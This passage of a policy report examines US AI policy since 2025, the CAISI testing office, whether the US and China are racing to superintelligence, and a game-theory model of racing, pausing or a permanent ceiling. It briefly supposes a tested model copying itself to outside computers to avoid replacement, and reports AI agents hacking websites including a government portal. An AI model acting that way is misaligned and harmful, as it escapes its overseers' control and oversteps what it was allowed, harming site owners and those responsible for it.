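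Towards the end, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He warned that countries would endanger the project Lafayette and the American founders had begun if they held themselves back on AI. In his one concession, he then said that not every worry about safety would "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

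The sword comparison helps to explain which concerns Vance was keeping. A sword does harm only when somebody swings it, so safety depends on the right people having it. People who fear loss of control think that superintelligence might act against whoever holds it, in which case nobody could hold it safely. Vance did not mention this possibility in the speech, although American officials had recognised it at both earlier summits.

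### The unsigned statement

The summit ended with a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence". Dozens of countries signed it, including France, China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. One of its priorities, quoted in Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, was to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

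Reuters reported that the American government gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that American officials disliked the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". If so, they may have objected more to the environmental and social language than to the word "safe".

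The British government did explain its decision not to sign, and its objection was almost the opposite of Vance's. A spokesman quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". He insisted the decision was not about the United States. Baroness Twycross, a government minister, repeated the explanation five months later in a letter to Lord Effingham, who had asked about the decision in the House of Lords. Twycross (2025) added that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

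The refusal to sign is poor evidence that Washington had rejected safety, because Britain also declined to sign and wanted the document to say more about security. Vance's speech is much better evidence because he gave his reasons in it.

Some listeners thought Vance's position would hurt the United States, even judged by his own goals. Gregory Allen, who works on AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, shared some of the concern about overregulation, but told NPR's Shivaram (2025) that "throwing out the baby with the bathwater" on safety could give China an opening to lead on the subject. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, also wanted less red tape, but in his closing address, which according to DW came after Vance had left, he argued that people would not trust AI without regulation.

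### Why a ban needs danger to count

Suppose government testers find that a new model copies itself to outside computers when it learns that its developer plans to replace it. Under the Seoul approach, the testers would check whether the model had crossed a threshold, and if it had, there would be a case for halting work. If safety is no reason for limits, the developer would treat the same finding as a fault to fix while training continues.

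A permanent ceiling depends more than any other restraint on governments accepting safety as a reason for limits. Once a government adopts a ceiling, nobody has to keep measuring the danger, but the government must first accept that some danger is grave enough to outweigh every future benefit. Vance told governments to concentrate on the benefits and described holding back as a threat to the future of free societies. An official who reasons this way will hardly ever find a danger large enough to justify stopping for good.

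A conditional prohibition also works only if danger counts as a reason for it and someone judges that danger for as long as the ban lasts. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does not name a judge. Whoever does this would have to test the strongest models, publish the results and have enough standing for governments and companies to listen. In the United States the obvious candidate was the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department that the Biden administration had set up in 2023.

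### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The old office had concentrated on understanding the risks inherent in AI and advising on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The new one would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", in Lutnick's words, while keeping AI systems secure. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made it the industry's main contact in the federal government and gave it several tasks:

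- It develops guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems.
- It tests models for capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- It compares American systems with those of adversaries, and looks for back doors and hidden malicious behaviour in the latter.
- It represents the United States abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

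The last task changed the office's role in diplomacy. At Seoul, ministers had expected safety institutes to share testing methods and help countries understand risk together. CAISI now also had to help stop other governments from acting on their own view of the risk, at least where doing so would burden American companies.

The word "demonstrable" matters most for superintelligence. Nobody has built superintelligence, so testers cannot show what it would do, as they can when an existing model helps a novice find flaws in software. If the pessimists are right, the first demonstration would be the catastrophe. A rule that counts only demonstrated risks therefore excludes the main argument for a ban unexamined. It now excludes less, because early forms of the problem have begun to appear. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks online, hacked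 into websites including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories then reported similar incidents. The Commerce Department's list of risks begins with "such as", so CAISI could study this behaviour without a new mandate.

In practice the testing continued. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model is capable of. *CAISI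 Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) adds that officials from other agencies can join in and that some tests can take place in classified settings. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined the scheme that month. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that, with OpenAI and Anthropic, this gave the government early access to models from all five major American laboratories, and judges that the centre's core function had stayed "largely the same" despite the new rhetoric.

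Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in July 2026, describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but being weak because nobody in the government or the industry has a legal duty to heed its results. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, part of it borrowed. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

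The office also lost some of its independence during 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November the office had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The office had no permanent leader, according to the same story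 in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Some test results may be worth keeping secret, since attackers can use a published flaw. But secrecy is a serious problem for a prohibition that ends with scientific consensus. Officials can use unpublished tests to warn a president, but they cannot use them to persuade scientists in other countries, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials have read the results correctly.

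### From the United Nations to Shenzhen

American officials also argued for Vance's position on international rules in other forums. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States did join the declaration of the next AI summit, in New Delhi, alongside China and dozens of other countries. The declaration was not binding, and Kratsios repeated at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

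Trump stated the position most broadly on 19 November 2026, in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, adding that his government would not allow it. He used "SI" to mean AI of every kind, but ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also quotes him calling the United States "the world leader in superintelligence". A reader of that report could easily think he had singled out the technology that campaigners want to forbid.

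In the same passage Trump called SI "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements", which "we have to be very careful in managing". Vance had conceded less in Paris, where he allowed only that safety concerns still had a place. Trump did not say what the bad elements were or who should manage them. The voluntary Accord of September is one example of management without legal limits. Taken literally, the rest of his sentence rules out domestic laws as well as foreign interference, because "anything to control" SI would include a law passed by Congress. But his subject was global regulation, and politicians do not always choose their words carefully, so the phrase is weak evidence that he meant to rule out domestic laws.

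Chinese president Xi Jinping, who hosted the meeting, had argued for more cooperation throughout the year. In July he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). This kind of cooperation means sharing open models and helping poorer countries use AI, which falls well short of agreeing to stop developing it.

Four days before Trump spoke, the United States had also signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to ANI, the agreement commits the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Like the export controls in the Action Plan, it involves chosen partners that do not include China.

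### Has Washington rejected safety or only regulation?

On a narrow reading, Washington has rejected only foreign rules and precautionary ones, meaning rules that restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the Paris speech as a rejection of European-style regulation. Much of the speech supports this reading. Vance attacked "excessive" regulation and "overregulation", his examples were European laws, and he said the world needed international regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it. His closing concession, Trump's reference to "bad elements" and the 40 or more evaluations at CAISI also support it.

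The broader reading is that the government rejects safety itself as a reason for limits. Paulo Carvao, writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, interpreted the institute's new name as a sign of a shift from long-term risk reduction to speed and competitiveness "above all" (Carvao (2025)). Vance's opening words support this interpretation, as does the demand for the opposite of risk aversion, which is about risk itself and not only about who regulates it. CAISI's unpublished reports are also hard to explain on the narrow reading, because a government that objected only to foreign and precautionary rules would have no obvious reason to keep its own evidence of danger from its own scientists.

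The best test of the two readings is how the administration responded when American models alarmed it in 2026. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, and that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Officials who thought that danger could never justify a limit would not have done this. However, hostility toward Anthropic may have mattered as much as fear of the models. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to relax its safeguards on autonomous weapons.

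The broad reading therefore goes too far, but the narrow one is incomplete. CAISI seems to have tested the blocked Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and its findings had little influence on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the outcome, and the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff soon pressed to restore access. Washington was willing to hold back particular models temporarily on its own authority, but it had not accepted any domestic or international rule that set in advance how much danger requires a developer to stop.

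## Whether there is a race with China, and how far ahead the United States is

Officials defend light regulation partly by saying that China is racing for the same prize and will not stop. "Race" can mean two things here. Nobody disputes that American and Chinese companies compete to sell AI, or that both governments want their own side to do well. The contested claim is that both countries are trying to build superintelligence first, because the winner will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. That claim gives a government a much stronger reason to refuse a ban, since a country can win back lost market share.

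### The argument that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, rejects the claim that the United States is in a race with China to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite the conclusion of his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that people in China mostly do not talk about AI as a race. In his view, the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

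Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He denies only that China is trying to get there first, so even if he is right, Americans could still have reason to fear that China will later decide to try.

The evidence for his view comes mostly from Chinese policy. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and China's leaders have not made AGI a national target. The government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get factories, hospitals and other users to adopt AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence.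 Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

By most of this evidence, the American government is not racing to build AGI either. Washington has not centralised computing power, and the Action Plan mentions AGI no more than China's plans do. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet American companies are trying to build superintelligence, and the government speeds them up with faster permits and fewer rules, whether or not it shares their goal. The same could be true in China, so judging whether China is racing requires looking at what its companies are doing as well as at official plans.

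### Industry's part in the story

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors finished "When the Chips Are Down", a paper on how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. One of them summarised it in the Transformer article. American fears date from 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors used the same argument to ask for a larger military AI budget. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, a data company, won contracts worth up to $249 million.

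Companies have also cited China to argue against specific safety rules. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan, at least once for every policy it wanted. One of those policies was looser copyright rules for AI training, as *Against racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage.

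Vance's suspicion of dominant companies that ask for safety rules should apply equally when they ask for fewer rules because of China, though a claim that serves a company's interests can still be true. The most damaging episode in the Transformer article dates from 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official, who seems to have checked the claim, later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

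Commercial interest only partly explains the idea of a race with China. The idea also came from people who took the dangers of AI seriously and wanted to slow China down because of them. Several officials who designed Biden's controls on chip exports came from research centres where people worried about advanced AI, and some of these officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Transformer traces part of this thinking to the think tanks CSET and RAND, both funded by Open Philanthropy. That foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

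Talk of a race may also help to start one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### Evidence that China is racing

The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech entitled "The Path Toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) translates in full. Wu described three stages:

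1. AI learns from human writing and approaches the best human performance in many subjects.
2. It assists people by using tools and carrying out complex tasks by itself. Wu placed the world at this stage.
3. It learns directly from raw data about the physical world, rebuilds its own training systems and surpasses humans.

He called AGI "a new beginning" and promised 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) for AI infrastructure over three years, with more to follow. ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology, thought this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

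A year later Alibaba was still pursuing it. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) reports plans for a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion in its current flagship. Wu also said his researchers had made "meaningful" progress in getting models to improve themselves with limited human involvement. That work matters more to a race than the size of the model, because the theory that the winner's lead becomes permanent rests on AI that does AI research.

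The state's position is less clear. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of cutting rules in the name of a race, still calls this language "battlefield rhetoric". Xi also warned of "unprecedented risks" in the same session. China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" for AGI, a weak commitment but more than the AI+ Initiative contained. Amadori and colleagues also cite a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics, and reports that the authorities told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. A government might do all of this for an important industry without having superintelligence in mind.

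The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes the opposite view from Ó hÉigeartaigh. He sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He seems right that the United States and China compete hard over AI in general. On superintelligence, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that at least one large Chinese company is trying to build it, and that the Chinese government supports the industry without having adopted that goal. Rendall and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still found that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. American policy could change this, and so could a breakthrough that convinced the Chinese government that the benefits of superintelligence were real.

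### How far ahead the United States is

In September 2026, Trump said, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Whether he is right depends on how the lead is measured.

The American advantage is largest in computing power. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Chinese executives estimated that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger than China's, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of computing to next-generation research while Chinese laboratories used most of theirs to serve customers. If so, the gap in computing for research is wider than the gap in total computing. American companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, while Alibaba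 plans to spend about $17 billion a year.

Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US* reports. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said the gap "may actually be widening". Zhipu had listed its shares that week, which gave Tang good reason to sound optimistic, so his pessimism deserves some weight. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who had recently left OpenAI, thought however that China could realistically catch up in three to five years.

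These forecasts are about whether China will overtake the United States, but China could stay close behind without doing so. In June 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reported that the newest Chinese models trailed closely behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that experts thought China was already ahead in everyday applications. The United States may therefore no longer be first if the measure is the most useful consumer products, but it still leads in the most powerful models, though by less than its computing power would suggest.

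Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability. If that rate holds, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power and no new chips would reach the same level roughly two years later, and one with a hundredth would reach it about four years later. Models that trail "closely" are presumably less far behind than that.

Imitation is a likely reason. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translation of the Beijing discussion, Yao says that once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams can usually figure it out within months, using very few chips. He thinks they are weaker at research into methods that may not work. If he is right, an American halt would deprive Chinese developers of some of the examples they follow, and they might slow down too. How much they would slow is uncertain, because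 they would still have everything already published, and Alibaba is now doing its own research on self-improvement.

### Selling chips to a rival

The Trump administration has loosened several controls on chip exports to China, though a government that believed it was racing China to superintelligence would be expected to withhold its best chips. In 2025 the administration let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which annoyed national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later also allowed sales of the more powerful H200, under certain conditions.

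The administration has a different idea of winning. David Sacks, who shaped the policy as Trump's AI adviser, said that victory means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export controls to push China into making its own. Nvidia, which earns money from the sales, makes a similar case. An official who doubts that AGI is near, as Krishnan does, has little reason to fear that a shipment of chips will determine which country leads this century.

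At the Beijing summit, Chinese developers named American export controls as one of the main things holding them back. Critics of chip sales to China can therefore argue that each advanced chip sold to these developers narrows the American lead where it is largest. Rendall and colleagues cite Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the H200 sales "unwise and unpopular" in the title of a post, but the lesson they draw is that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

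Sacks's prediction about Chinese chipmaking is hard to test. In September 2026, Alibaba announced a processor that it called the most powerful AI chip in China and said could work in clusters of up to 500,000. Permission to buy the H200 had not ended China's effort to make its own chips. But Chan (*Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*, 2026) links the chip to Beijing's push for homegrown computing power under American restrictions that still limited access, so Sacks could answer that the remaining controls were to blame. Xi had called for mastery of high-end chips before the H20 sales resumed, which suggests that China wants its own supply whatever Washington sells.

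The most coherent version of the policy is to sell China finished chips and withhold the machines that make them. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) describes the H200 decision as a display of American power, and denying China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as the strongest part of American strategy. Yao also named lithography as a main bottleneck. Under this policy, China would remain a customer that Washington could cut off, although it would keep the chips it had already bought. The policy fits a doctrine of staying ahead, or of having the largest AI ecosystem, but it is much harder to reconcile with "unchallenged" dominance because the chips make China stronger in the meantime.

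### What the lead can pay for

The smaller the American lead over China, the shorter the pause the United States could take alone without falling behind. If Chinese models are eight months behind and keep improving at the same rate, a six-month American pause would use up three quarters of the lead, and a one-year pause would put China ahead. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depends on American examples, but a government that judges every limit by its effect on the lead will probably not rely on that.

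A permanent ceiling is different because it would outlast any lead. Even a four-year lead would be gone in the fifth year if China carried on. The case for a ceiling therefore depends far more on China's intentions than on the size of the lead.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about those intentions, China has already partly shown the restraint that an American government might wait for before accepting limits. Beijing has declared no programme to build superintelligence, and it mainly plans to use AI to raise productivity, which a high enough ceiling would still allow. But it has not promised to forgo superintelligence, and it has let Alibaba announce that goal two years in a row. A ceiling would require the Chinese government to restrain its own companies, and the lack of a state project does not show that it would do so.

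## What racing, pausing and banning are worth to the leading country

China may not be racing to superintelligence, but American officials still have to decide what to do if it is. The usual answer is that a country acting in its own interest must race too. Roussel and colleagues argue against this in a May 2026 preprint using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of the seven authors have a stake in the answer because they belong to the Future of Life Institute, which launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but the formulas are simple enough for anyone to check.

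### The model

Two countries, a leader and a follower, each choose once between racing and pausing. One of them then builds superintelligence. Five quantities determine what each country can expect:

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far ahead the leader is, counting computing power, research and the size of its economy. Zero means the countries are level.
- Uncertainty (σ) covers doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. The higher it is, the less the gap determines who wins.
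- The safety level (s) is the probability that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is how bad loss of control would be, compared with a safe win, which is worth 1. Both countries bear this cost, whoever built the system.

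A safety level of 0.85 means a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure loosely on surveys, including data in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while its rival pauses gains speed, which counts as an extra 0.15 on its side of the gap. Each country's expected payoff is then:

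(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the country's own safety level and r is its rival's. The first bracket covers a win, where the country's payoff is 1 if it keeps control and −C if it does not. The second covers a defeat, where the country's payoff is 1 − W if the rival keeps control and −C if the rival does not.

When W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0. Catastrophe is then as bad as a safe defeat if C is 0, and as far below a safe defeat as a safe win is above it if C is 1.

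An outcome is stable if neither country could do better by changing its own choice alone. Depending on the five quantities, the countries end up in one of four situations:

- In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause.
- In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Each country prefers to pause if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.
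- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race.

### A worked case

Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.1. The leader then wins with probability 0.73 if both countries make the same choice. Each country has two thresholds for C, above which it would rather pause. In the formulas, B is (1 − s)/σ, which is 1.5 here.

| Country | What the rival does | The country pauses once C exceeds | Worked case |
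|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | 0.39 |
| Follower | Pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | 2.79 |
| Leader | Races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 | 4.3 |
| Follower | Races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 | 13.4 |

If C is 1, both countries race. The leader would pause if the follower did. But racing while the leader pauses would raise the follower's chance of winning from 27% to 62%, and the follower thinks that is worth the risk at this level of danger. The leader knows this, so it races too. Both do worse than they would if both paused, with the leader's payoff at 0.47 instead of 0.73 and the follower's at 0.08 instead of 0.27. In this case, an American official would be right to say that the country would like to stop but can't because of China.

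If C is 3, the countries may either race or pause together, depending on how much they trust each other. According to the payoff formula, the leader should pause if it sees at least a 17% chance that the follower will pause too. The follower needs to be about 86% sure that the leader will pause, because it will probably lose if it pauses and the leader races. If the United States is the leader, convincing China that America will pause is harder than convincing America that China will, and official American promises to achieve unchallenged dominance make it harder still.

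If C is 5, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower prefers to pause if the leader does. Subversion cannot occur in the worked case because the gap is too small. With a gap of 0.2, it occurs when C is between about 1.35 and 3.56. The leader is then so likely to win that it will not take a 15% risk to make its win certain, while the follower has little to lose.

These thresholds depend heavily on how much speed a country gains by racing. Roussel and colleagues set the gain equal to the risk, so accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe adds 0.15 on the capability scale, but there is no particular reason the two numbers should match. If the same risk brought a gain of 0.30, the leader would keep racing against a racing rival until C passed about 28. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which beliefs matter than for estimating how dangerous superintelligence must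 be before a country should stop.

### Adding a world without superintelligence

Roussel and colleagues call the cautious choice a moratorium, but it is what this report calls a pause. In their model, if both countries pause, the leader builds superintelligence safely 73% of the time and the follower does so the other 27%. The model does not cover a permanent ceiling.

It is easy to add one, though what follows is new arithmetic and not a result from the preprint. Let q be the value to each country of a world in which nobody ever builds superintelligence. Take q to be 0.5, halfway between a safe defeat and a safe win when W is 1. This involves several assumptions:

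- Both countries value such a world equally.
- Everyone obeys the ceiling, and enforcing it costs nothing.
- The figure includes the benefits of weaker AI and leaves out whatever only superintelligence could have provided.
- The leader gets no extra credit for staying ahead in chips or products.

No evidence supports setting q at 0.5 in particular. A government that mainly wants security might set it higher, and one that wants no rival at all would set it close to 0, because a ceiling leaves the rival in place.

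With these values, a safe mutual pause is worth 0.73 to the leader and 0.27 to the follower, while the ceiling is worth 0.5 to each, so the leader prefers the pause and the follower prefers the ceiling. The further ahead a country is, the more it gives up by accepting a ceiling. If the gap were 0.2, for example, the pause would be worth 0.88 to the leader. A leader can object to a ceiling on these grounds without ignoring safety, because the calculation assumes that the pause works perfectly.

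A pause might not make superintelligence perfectly safe. Suppose some risk remains after the pause, however long the countries wait. The leader then prefers the ceiling once C is high enough:

| Risk of catastrophe that remains after a pause | The leader prefers a permanent ceiling once C exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never, if q is 0.5 |
| 1% | 22 |
| 5% | 3.9 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 15%, the same as in a race | 0.8 |

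A leader's choice between a pause and a ceiling depends mostly on how much safer the extra time would make superintelligence. Someone who agrees with Yampolskiy should want a ceiling, while someone who expects alignment research to succeed should want a pause, even if they think a catastrophe would be terrible.

The ceiling also looks better when the realistic alternative is a race. When C is 1, the countries in the worked case fail to agree on a pause, and the leader gets 0.47 from the race that follows. A ceiling would give it slightly more, 0.5, so a leader could rationally accept a ceiling even though it would prefer a pause.

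Both countries would still have to obey the ceiling. If one secretly built superintelligence while the other complied, it would presumably win. When C is 1, that would be worth 0.70, compared with 0.5 for obeying the ceiling, and cheating would be the better choice until C reached about 2.3. If the other country noticed in time and raced too, a leader that cheated would be back in a race worth 0.47 to it and would have gained nothing. At moderate levels of danger, a ceiling therefore depends on inspections that catch cheating early.

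On these figures, the smaller the winner's advantage, the stronger the case for a pause over a ceiling, although people who want a ceiling often argue that the advantage is smaller than politicians think. If W is 0.5, even a safe defeat is worth 0.5, the same as a world without superintelligence. Both countries would then prefer a safe pause to a ceiling, since no outcome of the pause would be worse than the ceiling.

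### The doctrine in terms of the model

Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the Action Plan's demand for unchallenged dominance both imply a W close to 1. The plan's introduction and David Sacks's hope that the world will run on American technology suggest a lower W, since a country that loses customers can win them back.

The administration's view of C is less clear. Rendall and colleagues find that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. An official who thinks the danger is invented would set C at about 0 or even lower, because at 0 loss of control is still as bad as defeat.

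An official could also arrive at a C of 0 while taking the danger seriously. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a state that cares above all about its own survival, and so regards human extinction and complete domination by an enemy as equally bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison of this view with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view, which implies a very high C. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

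In the worked case, both countries race if W is 1 and C is 0. The doctrine therefore follows from its assumptions, and critics have to show that those assumptions are wrong. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the worked case | A mutual pause is possible once C exceeds | A mutual pause is the only stable outcome once C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 4.3 |
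| W falls to 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| σ rises to 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| The countries are level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The gap grows to 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Doubts about the prize matter about as much as fear of the technology. If W fell below about 0.26, a mutual pause would be possible even with C at 0. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause easier, because extra speed then does less to secure a win. By this reasoning, an adviser such as Sriram Krishnan, who dismisses the idea that AGI is near, should find a pause easier to accept than an official who expects superintelligence in two years, though in practice his doubt probably also makes him see less need for one.

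A larger lead makes the leader readier to pause but gives the follower more reason to gamble, so the danger has to be greater before the two can agree. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, level countries can agree on a pause at a lower C than the worked case requires, but mutual suspicion can keep them racing until C is almost 9. This result is less simple than their statement that racing dominates when the countries are nearly level.

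Roussel and colleagues are fairly optimistic that governments are coming to see C as higher. They cite Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration, the new safety institutes and polls, including a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. The polls are reasonable evidence about the public, but nearly all the evidence about governments dates from before Trump returned to office. His administration's decisions to hold back some models in 2026 would have been more relevant, though still ambiguous.

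### Does racing defeat itself?

In the model, W and C are separate, so a government can believe that the prize is huge and the danger small. Katzke and Futerman argue that these beliefs are inconsistent. They grant what supporters of a race usually assume, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, but argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

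Their argument about loss of control seems the strongest. Superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap, since other countries could copy gradual progress or interfere with it. A sudden leap would leave very little time to check whether existing control methods still work, and a system able to defeat every army on earth could also defeat its makers. If they are right, a high W comes with a high C and a safety level below 0.85.

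They also expect a race to risk war. A nuclear power that thought American superintelligence would soon make its weapons useless might attack data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this, and think each fails:

- Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to race either.
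- The United States might hide how close it was. This is unlikely to work, given the size of the data centres and the number of people involved.
- Rivals might hold off because they expected to win. But that would mean a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

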